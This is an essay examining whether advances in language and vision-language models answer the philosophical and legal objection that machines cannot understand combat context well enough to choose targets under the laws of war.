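# Does progress in machine common sense answer the battlefield understanding objection to autonomous weapons?

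## The battlefield understanding objection and the ideas it relies on

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. The battlefield understanding objection is that armies should not use such weapons because machines cannot understand the morally relevant context of combat, which determines whom a soldier may attack. This objection is distinct from the worry that nobody may be held accountable for a machine's mistakes, and from the view that it is wrong to leave a killing to a machine however well it performs.

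Critics developed this objection around 2010. Laboratory systems of that time could match a face in a still photograph against a database, but they could not identify what the person was doing. Language models, which learn from text, and vision-language models, which also learn from images, now do well on many tests of everyday, physical and social reasoning. Whether this progress answers the critics depends on exactly what they claimed, and they made several claims that are easy to confuse.

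### A child by the road

Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that AI cannot replace human judgement in close ground combat. Ramos's example of a child crouching by the roadside illustrates most of the difficulty, because the child could be playing, hiding, injured, or planting a bomb.

Suppose a drone's camera picks up the child, and software labels the figure "person", or even "child, crouching". The label is correct in all four cases, so it cannot help to tell them apart. Somebody trying to understand the scene would check whether the child's hands are working at loose earth or holding a shin, whether other children are nearby and laughing or keeping their distance, and whether there was gunfire a minute ago. None of these details settles the matter alone, because the meaning of each depends on the others. For example,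 loose earth is a bad sign beside a military supply route at night, but beside a vegetable plot in the morning it probably means the child is gardening.

Recognising objects yields a list of what is in view. Understanding a scene means knowing which of those objects matter, how they relate to each other and what is likely to happen next. Weapons already in service illustrate the difference. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, describes the Israeli Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives on the radar if it is not friendly. The Harpy may identify the radar correctly, but it cannot tell whether the radar stands on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

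### The rules that apply to the child

Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. A Human Rights Watch (2012) report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons, notes that lawyers have no agreed definition of direct participation. Roughly, it means engaging in military operations or directly supporting them. So soldiers may not target a child who is playing, hiding or hurt, but a child burying a bomb is probably a lawful target.

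The objection concerns moral context as well as legal categories, because a lawful attack can still be wrong. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a child pointing a gun at a robot. Shooting the child might be legal, but a human soldier might think of their own children, hold fire and try to capture the child instead.

Protocol I of 1977, an addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when that person's status is in doubt. An attacker who cannot tell which of the four children is in view must therefore treat the child as protected.

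In a variation on the example, the figure is an adult fighter who really was laying a bomb, and a first shot has put him on the ground. A fighter who is out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or unconsciousness is *hors de combat*, and nobody may attack him. Human Rights Watch describes a robot sentry in this position. The person it shot may have fallen from the force of the blast, may be faking, may have a slight wound or may be unable to fight. Whether a second shot is lawful depends on which of these is true, and they can look the same from a distance.

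When civilians are nearby, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Sharkey splits this into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the munition that does the least damage once somebody has decided to strike, and the US military already had software for that in 2012. The hard problem is deciding whether to use force at all, given the particular bystanders and the expected military gain. Human Rights Watch quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross's commentary that proportionality "must above all be a question of common sense and good faith" for commanders.

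### What the critics said machines lacked

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, made one of the early statements of the problem in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009). Sharkey wrote that a computer can carry out any procedure that a person can write in a programming language. "If civilian, do not shoot" is easy to write, but it is useless unless the programmer can also write down what a civilian is, and the laws of war do not supply that definition. Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, and Sharkey reads the 1949 Geneva Convention as requiring the use of common sense. In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), Sharkey and Lucy Suchman wrote that there is no adequate definition of a civilian "that can be translated into a recognition algorithm".

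The definition argument has weakened more than the rest of Sharkey's case. Nobody has written a definition of a cat that a computer could use either, but image classifiers can recognise cats because they learn the category from labelled pictures. Learning moves the difficulty to the labelling, though, because somebody has to mark one crouching figure as a threat and another as a civilian, and that person uses the same common sense that Sharkey said the law appeals to.

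Besides the problem of definitions, Sharkey's 2012 article lists two further things that robots lacked: sensors good enough to separate fighters from civilians or to recognise the wounded and the surrendering, and common-sense reasoning about the battlefield. Sharkey argued that robots would still lack this reasoning even if their sensors became adequate. He suspected that human-level discrimination might be "computationally intractable", but added in a footnote that some unforeseen event could still change his mind. Evidence could therefore overturn at least this critic's position.

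In a 2012 chapter that Human Rights Watch quotes, the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello were more specific about what the missing common sense has to do. When some of the people present are not combatants, a soldier has to work out who is who, and this "frequently requires the attribution of intention". That means attributing mental states, such as what a person wants, believes or fears. Sharkey also requires this ability, which he calls "theory of mind", and his examples show why recognizing visible objects is not enough. Children may carry rifles because someone has forced them to, and the rifles may be empty. Insurgents digging at the roadside may be burying their dead. Human Rights Watch adds the example of a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier, where a machine might register one person charging and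 two people armed.

Guarini and Bello also made a stronger claim, that a system without emotions could not predict other people's feelings or actions from its own states, because it has no emotional states to start from. This seems right, but it rules out only one method of prediction. A system that feels no fear might still predict what a frightened mother will do from a very large record of what frightened people have done. Such predictions may or may not be good enough, and the system would still need to attribute intentions to people, whatever method it used.

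### The objection step by step

Put together, the argument runs:

1. Whoever decides on an attack can decide lawfully and morally only with a grasp of the context.
2. Grasping the context takes common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and situations that lets someone see what matters unprompted.
3. Machines lack common sense.
4. So machines should not decide on attacks.

Progress in AI bears on the third premise, that machines lack common sense, but not on the first two, which rest on the law and on a view of what judgement involves. Anyone who rejects those two has to argue against them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, for example, contends that critics misunderstand distinction and ignore important aspects of how militaries are developing and deploying these weapons.

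The premise about machines also has two readings. It can be an empirical claim about present machines, which better machines could make false, or an in-principle claim about any machine. Sharkey's footnote fits the empirical reading. Human Rights Watch is closer to the in-principle reading when it writes that technological fixes could not give a weapon the ability to relate to and understand humans. A high test score is evidence against the empirical claim but may not be evidence against the in-principle claim.

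Diplomats are still debating the conclusion. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining these weapons. In November, according to Jurist, the parties to the UN's conventional weapons convention failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and will decide its legal force afterwards.

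### The frame problem

People expected common sense to be very hard to build largely because of the frame problem, the problem of how a reasoner picks out what is relevant without checking everything that is not. The name began as a technical term in logic-based AI for the problem of representing all the things an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this technical version as more or less solved. Philosophers adopted the name for the broader problem, which Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to relevance that depends on context.

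The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot called R1 has to rescue its spare battery from a room that also contains a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 has stored the fact that the bomb is on the wagon, but its program does not infer that moving the wagon will also move the bomb, and the bomb destroys the robot.

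The designers conclude that the robot must work out the side effects of its actions. Their next model, R1D1, deduces that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off while the robot is partway through a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The designers then decide that the robot must separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. They build R2D1 to do this, but the bomb goes off again while the robot sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore.

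R2D1's failure is instructive because sorting the relevant from the irrelevant item by item still means checking everything. People evidently do something else. In Dennett's example, making a midnight snack depends on knowing that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle and that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar cannot also be spreading the mayonnaise. Nobody recites such facts while making a sandwich, yet anyone told that the turkey was poisoned would change the plan at once. This takes more than a store of facts, because the right fact has to come up quickly and at the right moment.

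Klincewicz (2015) applied the story to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*. He criticized the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposal for an "ethical governor", software that permits a weapon to fire only when the evidence satisfies every condition drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Klincewicz objected that the governor needs the relevant evidence as input, but Arkin's design does not specify how the machine finds out what is relevant. If the weapon examines every possible lethal consequence, it sits idle like R1D1 and R2D1. If it acts without doing so, it is rash like R1, and people who should not die are killed. Klincewicz added that human soldiers at least know when to stop thinking.

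At the roadside, the first weapon is still processing the goats, the parked van and the colour of the child's shirt when a patrol drives over the bomb. The second fires at anything that crouches near a road. The second failure is worse in law, because the rule about doubt requires holding fire when the child's status is unclear, and the frozen weapon has at least done that. But an army has little use for a weapon that freezes, and Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, warns that such paralysis might lead decision-makers to leave out the ethical checks altogether.

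Briggs also shows that the problem arises even in a very simple case. His imaginary robot has one moral rule, never to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. It refuses an order to knock down the forbidden red tower, but when told to go straight ahead with the red tower in its path, it drives through the tower. Briggs repairs that fault, but then the operator says that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, and the robot drives through it again. The next version trusts its own sensors over the operator's word, so the operator lies about who owns the tower, and the robot is deceived again. The robot's moral reasoning is correct each time, and all its mistakes come from the description of the situation it reasons from. In a war, many of the people a robot observes have good reason to make that description false.

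Klincewicz allowed that the frame problem may not affect networks that work by statistical association in the same way as Dennett's robots, which manipulate symbols according to rules of inference. In 2015 he called sophisticated programs of that sort a promissory note. Language models are broadly networks of this kind, but that does not mean they escape the problem.

### The models behind the new test results

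A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Training software then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. After trillions of these corrections, the network can plausibly continue most kinds of text, which requires a lot of information about the world. For example, a sentence about a boy who crouches and twists two wires together tends to continue differently from one about a boy who crouches and picks up a marble.

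Developers then train the network further with examples of instructions and good responses, and with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the software rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Much of the recent improvement in reasoning comes from this stage, where models learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. No one enters a definition of a civilian or a list of what is relevant to a crouching child at any stage.

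A vision-language model takes images or video as well as text. Usually, a second network, the image encoder, divides a picture into small patches and converts each one into a list of numbers in the same form the language model uses for words. Developers train the combined model on pictures paired with text, such as captions, and then on questions and answers about pictures. The model usually receives video as a series of still frames.

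An ordinary object detector shown the child by the road returns a box and a label. A vision-language model can return a sentence, perhaps that a child is squatting beside a drain and seems to be tying something, and can list reasons why a child might do that. In 2012, Sharkey thought that machines might move towards some limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within fifty years. The model's description may still be an unreliable account of what the child is doing.

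Grounding is the connection between a system's words or symbols and the things in the world they stand for. The phrase "tying something" lacks grounding if the system produces it only from what captions usually mention, without using any information about this child's hands. Klincewicz raised an early form of this worry when he pointed out that Dennett simply stipulates that the symbol "wagon" in R1's program refers to the wagon. Brittleness is failure on small changes to a problem that would not trouble a person who understood it, as when a model's verdict on the child changes because someone has reworded the question. Domain shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use, such as between holiday photographs from the web and a grainy thermal image from a drone.

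## The view that no test result could answer the objection

Some critics would keep their objection even if a vision-language model described every crouching child correctly, because they think no machine could, even in principle, grasp the moral context of an attack. They defend this view with three arguments that people often treat as one. The first is that machines run on code and nobody can put moral judgement into code. The second is that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even when it does the right thing. The third is that words mean nothing to a machine. Systems that learn from examples pose a serious problem for the argument about code, but much less of one for the arguments about reasons and meaning.

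### Putting moral judgement into code

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made the arguments about code and reasons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They wanted objections that better engineering could not remove, so complaints about poor sensors did not qualify. Their argument about code runs:

1. A weapon can exercise moral judgement only if someone can codify moral judgement, which means reducing it to a complete list of principles.
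2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. So no autonomous weapon can exercise it.

The claim that nobody can codify moral judgement has good support. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a set of moral rules is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, holds that people judge each case by its own details and not by general principles. If a woman is running towards a checkpoint, the guards usually have a reason to be wary, but if a building behind her has just exploded, her running is a reason to let her through. A programmer could add an exception for people fleeing, but an attacker could then pretend to flee. Even philosophers who believe in general principles mostly accept that it takes judgement to see whether a principle applies to a particular case.

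Purves and colleagues said much less to defend the claim that a machine needs a code. They relied on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, who doubted that formal rules could reproduce what people do by tacit skill. That doubt applies to Arkin's ethical governor, because programmers would have to write out its conditions, but not to a language model, which picks up patterns from a vast number of examples. Researchers have trained some models directly on people's moral judgements.

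A defender of the argument can reply that a trained network is also a code, since it is a finite file of numbers and a fixed procedure for multiplying them. This is true only in a broader sense of "code" than McDowell and Dancy use. They deny that anyone could write down principles that a person with no moral sensitivity could apply by rote. They do not deny that a physical process can produce good moral judgements, since a human brain does. Arandjelović makes this point in *A Case for 'Killer Robots'* by asking what interpretation could be if not mechanistic, given that the brain obeys the laws of physics as a boiling kettle does. Machines need a procedure that a computer can run, but they do not need a list of principles, and McDowell and Dancy have given no reason to think that such a procedure cannot produce good moral judgements.

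Arandjelović also argues, less convincingly, that nobody can codify moral judgement because individuals are inconsistent and differ from one another. McDowell's point would hold even for a single, perfectly consistent judge, because no rules she could write would fully capture her good sense.

A weaker version of the argument survives. Any set of training examples is finite, and if Dancy is right, a detail that counted one way in a thousand checkpoint scenes may count the other way in the next. The network has to generalize from its examples to the new scene, and it may not do so as a good judge would. This version is an empirical claim, because we can check it by testing the network on new scenes.

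Purves and colleagues could instead insist that a network which gets every new case right still isn't judging. They mention several things that judgement might require, including conscious experience and practical wisdom, without settling on one. But this objection concerns what lies behind a correct verdict, not whether judgement can be codified, so it belongs to their argument about reasons. The codification argument therefore fails as a separate in-principle argument.

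Burri argues in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* (2018) that a targeting decision is not always morally flawed just because a weapon made it. In passages that Arandjelović quotes, she leaves the moral reasoning to a conscientious commander, who deploys the weapon only where it can identify conditions sufficient to make an attack permissible. This might work for a weapon that hunts submarines in an empty stretch of ocean. It helps little with the child by the road, because nobody can list in advance the visible conditions that would make firing permissible.

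### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues argue that something would still be wrong with using an autonomous weapon even if it never attacked anyone it should not. They support this with stories about soldiers.

In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) quotes at length a story about a sociopath who joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, while his country is defending itself against invasion. He does not see hurting someone as a reason not to do something, though he is not a sadist. He kills many enemy soldiers, always within the rules of distinction and proportionality. In a companion story, a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group enlists because the invaders belong to it, and he kills them lawfully. Most readers feel uneasy about sending either man to war, although neither breaks a rule.

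Purves and colleagues make the same point with an everyday example borrowed from two other philosophers. Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, but giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. The outward act is identical, so the difference must come from the reason behind it.

They then argue that to act for a reason, an agent must have attitudes such as beliefs and desires, or must regard some consideration as counting in favour of acting. They hold that a computer program has no such attitudes. Like the sociopath, an autonomous weapon may therefore spare the injured child every time, but never because the child would suffer.

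This argument already assumes perfect conduct, so perfect test scores would not answer it. A test compares a model's answers with an answer key, and the sociopath's answers would match the key. Asking the model to explain itself would not help either. A model can write that it held fire because the child might be hurt, but the sociopath could learn to say the same thing.

Purves and colleagues argue that there is always a moral reason against letting a machine make life-or-death decisions, however well it performs. They do not argue for an absolute ban, because other reasons can outweigh this one, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. In their landmine example, a mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because it would choose whom to kill without acting for the right reasons. It would still be better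 than an ordinary mine at sparing civilians.

Two of the three philosophers, Purves and Jenkins, later argued with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, concern about motives would count in favour of the machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that a weapon incapable of acting for wrong reasons is morally preferable to regular troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. This reply works well for the racist, whose vile motive a machine would lack, but less well for the sociopath, who has no vile motive and still seems the wrong man to send.

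Burri has a better explanation of the unease about the sociopath. As Arandjelović reports her argument, his conduct is good only because a decent superior gives him decent orders. Readers may be reacting to what he would do under a worse officer, even though the story rules that out. If so, their reaction is about reliability and tells them little about a weapon that by assumption never goes wrong. (No real weapon will meet that assumption. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats it as certain that military robots will sometimes err.)

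Others deny that a soldier's motives matter in the way the objection requires. *Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) argues that Purves and colleagues confuse what makes an agent good with what makes an act good. On that view, the racist soldier is a bad man who performs permissible acts. Dombrovszki argues that, because of the chain of command, it may be enough that the commander giving the orders has the right intention. He adds that autonomous weapons resemble sociopaths by design, since armies want machines that follow directions precisely.

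In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller challenges critiques that rest on machines not being human, and holds that people misuse the word "decision" when they apply it to these weapons. If he is right, the reasons that matter belong to the people who built and launched the weapon. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that machines deserve scrutiny even if they do not decide as people do, because they transform the role of the humans who used to decide. In the roadside case, for example, an officer who launched the drone an hour earlier may have had excellent reasons for the mission but none concerning the child.

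The argument about reasons also differs somewhat from the battlefield understanding objection. The sociopath understands the battlefield well enough to tell who is surrendering and who is reaching for a rifle, but he has no concern for them. The argument gives people a reason to dislike autonomous weapons, but no reason to think the weapons will misread the scene. Skerker and colleagues offer a new argument that does involve understanding. They argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to opponents who can reason morally, and that a machine cannot understand the value of human life because it has no personal projects and no sense of its own mortality. Telling a child with an injured leg from a child with a bomb takes a different kind of understanding.

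### Whether words mean anything to a machine

The argument from meaning is older than the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English for matching shapes with other shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does just what he does in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

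A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and would still understand nothing. His critics can say that the memorised program would amount to a second mind using the same brain, and that Searle would not notice its understanding any more than he notices the workings of his visual cortex.

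There is also reason to distrust the intuition. A language model with a hundred billion adjustable numbers needs roughly two hundred billion multiplications and additions to produce each word fragment. A man doing one operation a second would need more than six thousand years per fragment, so it is hard to know what to conclude from what he would or would not notice.

Another reply is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach him as more characters, which he would match by rule without knowing that they came from a camera. His answer applies directly to vision-language models, which receive pictures as lists of numbers. Anyone persuaded by the Chinese room should therefore think that adding images to these models' input doesn't give them understanding.

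The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad took a more practical view in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He compared a system that only manipulates symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. He proposed that some basic words should get their meaning from the system's own ability to pick out objects through its senses, and that neural networks might learn which features of the sensory input to use. Other words can then get their meaning from the basic ones. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra the first time they see one.

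Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of their messages, but it has never seen anything on land. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that an angry bear is chasing her and asks what to do, since she has only some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus cannot help because it does not know what "bear" and "stick" refer to. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning.

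Language models, including some trained only on text, can now give the islander sensible advice about bears. This shows that a system without experience of bears can be more useful in an emergency than the story suggests. It does not refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, because the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while the models learned from a large part of the web, where many people have described bears and what to do about them.

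Bender and Koller's claim does not cover vision-language models, because they limited it to systems trained on form alone. Training on captioned pictures links words to images, so the model learns to apply "dog" to dogs in photographs it has never processed. This is close to what Harnad asked for. If the model describes a child as tying something, a tester can alter the picture so that the child's hands are empty. The phrase is grounded in the picture if the description then changes.

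The link works best for words that have a characteristic look, such as "crouching". "Civilian" has no such look, and "surrendering" does not always have one, since a man lying face down may be giving up or taking aim. Harnad's zebra example suggests how such words could get their meaning indirectly, but the chain from "civilian" passes through "combatant" to matters such as membership, orders and intentions, which are not visible in the way stripes are. A model also learns from captions how people describe pictures, not what happens next when someone acts on the description. So images supply part of the grounding, mainly for objects and postures, and least for the categories that determine who may be attacked.

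Searle's Chinese room argument gives no reason to expect mistakes, because it assumes that the room's answers are perfect. If a weapon contained such a room, and the room were right about every crouching child, the man's ignorance of Chinese would not cause any child's death. Some philosophers conclude that only performance matters. To argue from the Chinese room to civilian deaths, a critic needs the further premise that a system without understanding will eventually make mistakes, and that premise can be tested.

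### Rules that need someone on the spot

Suchman, an anthropologist who spent twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, bases her argument on how people follow orders. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), a briefing paper for the UN's expert meeting on autonomous weapons, she observes that an order never fully specifies the situations it covers. It doesn't need to, because whoever carries it out can work out on the spot how it applies. Suchman calls this "strategic vagueness" and regards it as a strength. An order to let civilians through a checkpoint is useful because the officer who gave it did not try to describe every civilian who might arrive.

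The laws of war depend on the same ability, because soldiers can apply the rule of distinction only if they understand the situation they are in. Suchman argues that a machine's designers must state unambiguously the conditions under which it should act. That works for an assembly-line robot, because engineers arrange its surroundings to suit its sensors. In combat nobody can arrange the surroundings, and the enemy tries to make the designers' assumptions fail.

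Stated like this, the argument has the same weakness as the one about code, since designers of learning systems do not state the conditions. Suchman anticipated this in a footnote, writing that learning algorithms still depend on data in specified formats and not on an "open-ended" range of input. The footnote is now partly out of date, because a vision-language model accepts almost any picture and any question about it. But a model's input can still be more limited than a soldier's. A soldier who is unsure about the child can call out, walk round to see the hands or ask a neighbour, while a model that receives a few frames of video has to work with those frames. An engineer could build a drone that circles and looks again, but it would still be poor at questioning a neighbour.

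Suchman also gives a reason to discount test results that does not depend on any theory of meaning. She takes it from the computer scientist David Parnas, who criticised the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s. Parnas distinguished between whether software meets its specification and whether the specification suits the conditions in which people will use the software. Simulated tests can help to answer the first question, but only repeated trials in those conditions, or experience of real use, can answer the second. Suchman argues that neither such trials nor such experience is possible for complex weapons with deadly consequences. That may be too strong, since armies at war do gather experience of their weapons, but the errors harm the people under attack. Parnas's distinction also applies to learning systems, because a high score on one set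 of scenes does not establish that the set resembles the next war.

### An officer who had every input and was wrong

Ramos states the in-principle view bluntly: "AI computes; it does not judge." He writes that a computer compares arrays of pixels with statistical patterns it has learned and does not see a child, a rifle or a broom, whereas soldiers infer intent and weigh social cues. He says the problem is judgement, not data or computing power.

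Ramos's own experience complicates this. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

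The human in this episode judged wrongly, so it does not show that human judgement succeeds where computation fails. All his information pointed the same way, and a machine with the same information might well have fired too. Ramos concedes that an AI system which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The story best illustrates that somebody was there to say "my decision", but that concerns accountability, which is a different objection. The story also supports using AI to check a commander's picture of the scene, which Ramos accepts as long as a person still decides.

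### What would change the objector's mind

We can tell an in-principle objection from an empirical one by asking what test result would persuade the objector to give it up. If none would, the objection is in-principle, and progress on tests is irrelevant to it. Otherwise, the objector has made a prediction that is fair to check.

Searle held that no answers from the room, however good, would show understanding. He thought machines could understand, since he regarded the brain as a machine, but he would want evidence that a computer had the same causal powers as a brain. Test scores could not answer the argument about right reasons either, though other discoveries might. In 2015 Purves and colleagues said that their claims, if correct, would hold for all future AI. Skerker and colleagues write more cautiously that machines probably cannot act for reasons until they have something like conscious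 beliefs and desires, and that this is decades away "if it is possible at all". Their position therefore rests partly on a forecast about technology. They also count the worry that weapons cannot tell legitimate from illegitimate targets among the technical concerns that would lose their force if AI became good enough.

Harnad is on the empirical side, because he described what a grounded system would have to do. Bender and Koller are harder to place. They claim that form alone cannot, even in principle, teach meaning, and no conversation with the octopus would refute that. But their story also predicts that the octopus will fail to help someone facing a bear, and it is persuasive largely because of that predicted failure. A reader who was convinced by the bear example ought to be less convinced now.

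The shift from an empirical claim to a claim of impossibility is clearest in Suchman's paper. She first says her argument rests "not on principle, but rather on empirical evidence", and she puts the burden of proof on those who expect machines to succeed, which invites them to produce results. By the end she calls the problem "unsolvable" and human judgement "irreplaceable". A lack of progress up to 2016 could justify calling the problem unsolved, but calling it unsolvable requires the premise that designers must write the conditions down, which learning systems have weakened.

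Ramos writes that AI "structurally cannot" replace a human in close ground combat, which sounds like a claim about any machine. But his evidence is that modern AI does well in structured, repeatable settings with plenty of data, and that ground combat is the opposite. He also allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude and over the open ocean. If the whole trouble were that machines compute without judging, he should object to their use there too, since they compute the same way over the ocean as in a city street. The difference is that the street is more cluttered and deceptive, and tests can measure how well a machine copes with clutter and deception.

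## The views that make the objection a matter of performance

Many people on both sides of the debate accept that evidence about how well machines perform could settle it, but disagree about what the evidence shows. Some hold that machines are not yet good enough to choose targets. Others answer that a machine only has to do as well as the soldiers it replaces, and that soldiers do worse than critics imagine. Still others argue that critics test for the wrong ability, because the laws of war require less of a weapon than critics suppose, as long as its commander uses it in the right place.

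### Machines that are not good enough yet

Winter (2020), in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, argued that a weapon can respect distinction only if it can observe and recognise what is in front of it and exercise judgement based on an awareness of the situation. Winter, a law lecturer at Newcastle University, thought that machines might already be better than people at observing and recognising but were still much worse at judgement. He concluded that using autonomous weapons with the technology of the time would be unlawful.

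The words "current level" limit that conclusion to the technology of its time. Winter still held it in 2023, when he gave evidence to a House of Lords committee. According to Newcastle Law School's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems* (2023), he stressed that AI could perform specific tasks such as image recognition but lacked the advanced reasoning needed to tell combatants from non-combatants. Language models have become much better at reasoning since then, so his conclusion needs newer evidence, though it may still be right.

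Schieman (2022), of the US Military Academy at West Point, explains in *LAWS and the Law* that the judging is hard because lawmakers write the laws of war in ordinary language. Protocol I requires forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" against civilian losses, and how strict that rule is depends on what "reasonable" means. Schieman has the same difficulty with a rule for his son. When he tells him not to hit people, he probably means never to hit anyone who isn't physically harming him, and even then he struggles to state all the exceptions.

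Soldiers also have to interpret the rules together. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles, even ones that seem to be collecting the wounded, because fighters have used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. A soldier at the scene has to reconcile the local rule with the purpose of the Conventions, with no guidance in either text on how to do so.

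Schieman considers the obvious reply that commanders only want machines that act within the law, whatever goes on inside them. He has some sympathy with it, but he distinguishes complying with a rule from following it. Someone typing at a desk complies with the rule against murder, although the rule has nothing to do with why they are typing. Similarly, a network trained on examples of lawful attacks might comply in every familiar case without having learned that targeting civilians is always illegal. It would have learned something close to that rule, and the difference would show only in an unfamiliar case. Nobody could predict which case, because nobody can tell by inspecting the network what it has learned.

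Schieman wrote soon after the release of ChatGPT. Developers can now give a language model the text of the rule and prompt it to apply that text, so the law is no longer only implicit in the training examples. But a model can generate a correct statement of a rule and then produce an output that breaks it. Researchers can measure how often this happens, and Schieman himself says that whether machines will overcome these difficulties is an empirical question.

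Anthropic, which sells such models, has also said they are not ready. Its head, Amodei (2026), explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* why the company would not let the US military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general models of the day, are "simply not reliable enough" for this. He added that, without proper oversight, nobody could rely on such weapons to show the critical judgement that professional troops show every day, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today".

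The objection is to the models' reliability, not to autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital, and said fully autonomous ones might also prove critical for national defence. Anthropic offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, but he says the department did not accept. The department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military". That accusation is about who should decide and does not address whether the models are reliable.

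Anthropic had a commercial reason to describe its products as ready, so its statement that they are not carries some weight. But the statement includes no error rate and no threshold for acceptable performance. It also compares the models with "highly trained, professional troops", and some defenders of autonomous weapons think this comparison makes the troops look better than they are.

### Soldiers as the standard

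Arkin, the roboticist who proposed the ethical governor, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that unmanned systems could come to behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. If they did, he writes, fewer noncombatants would die, even if the machines were "still imperfect". His case begins with how soldiers behave. In a 2009 book that Schieman summarises, Arkin cites a US Army mental health survey in which soldiers back from Iraq expressed permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. A robot would not be angry, afraid or frustrated. Engineers could also give it better sensors than a soldier has and set it to be more cautious about harming bystanders.

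Heller provides much more evidence about the soldiers. He argues that critics compare machines with an idealised person who perceives accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. He returns to the Human Rights Watch example of a frightened mother running after two children with toy guns. In his version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours, is terrified of dying and has recently seen a friend killed. The children are now fifteen. The boys survive only if the soldier recognises that the mother is afraid and not angry, realises that they are playing, concludes that they are no threat, and lowers his weapon before he fires by reflex.

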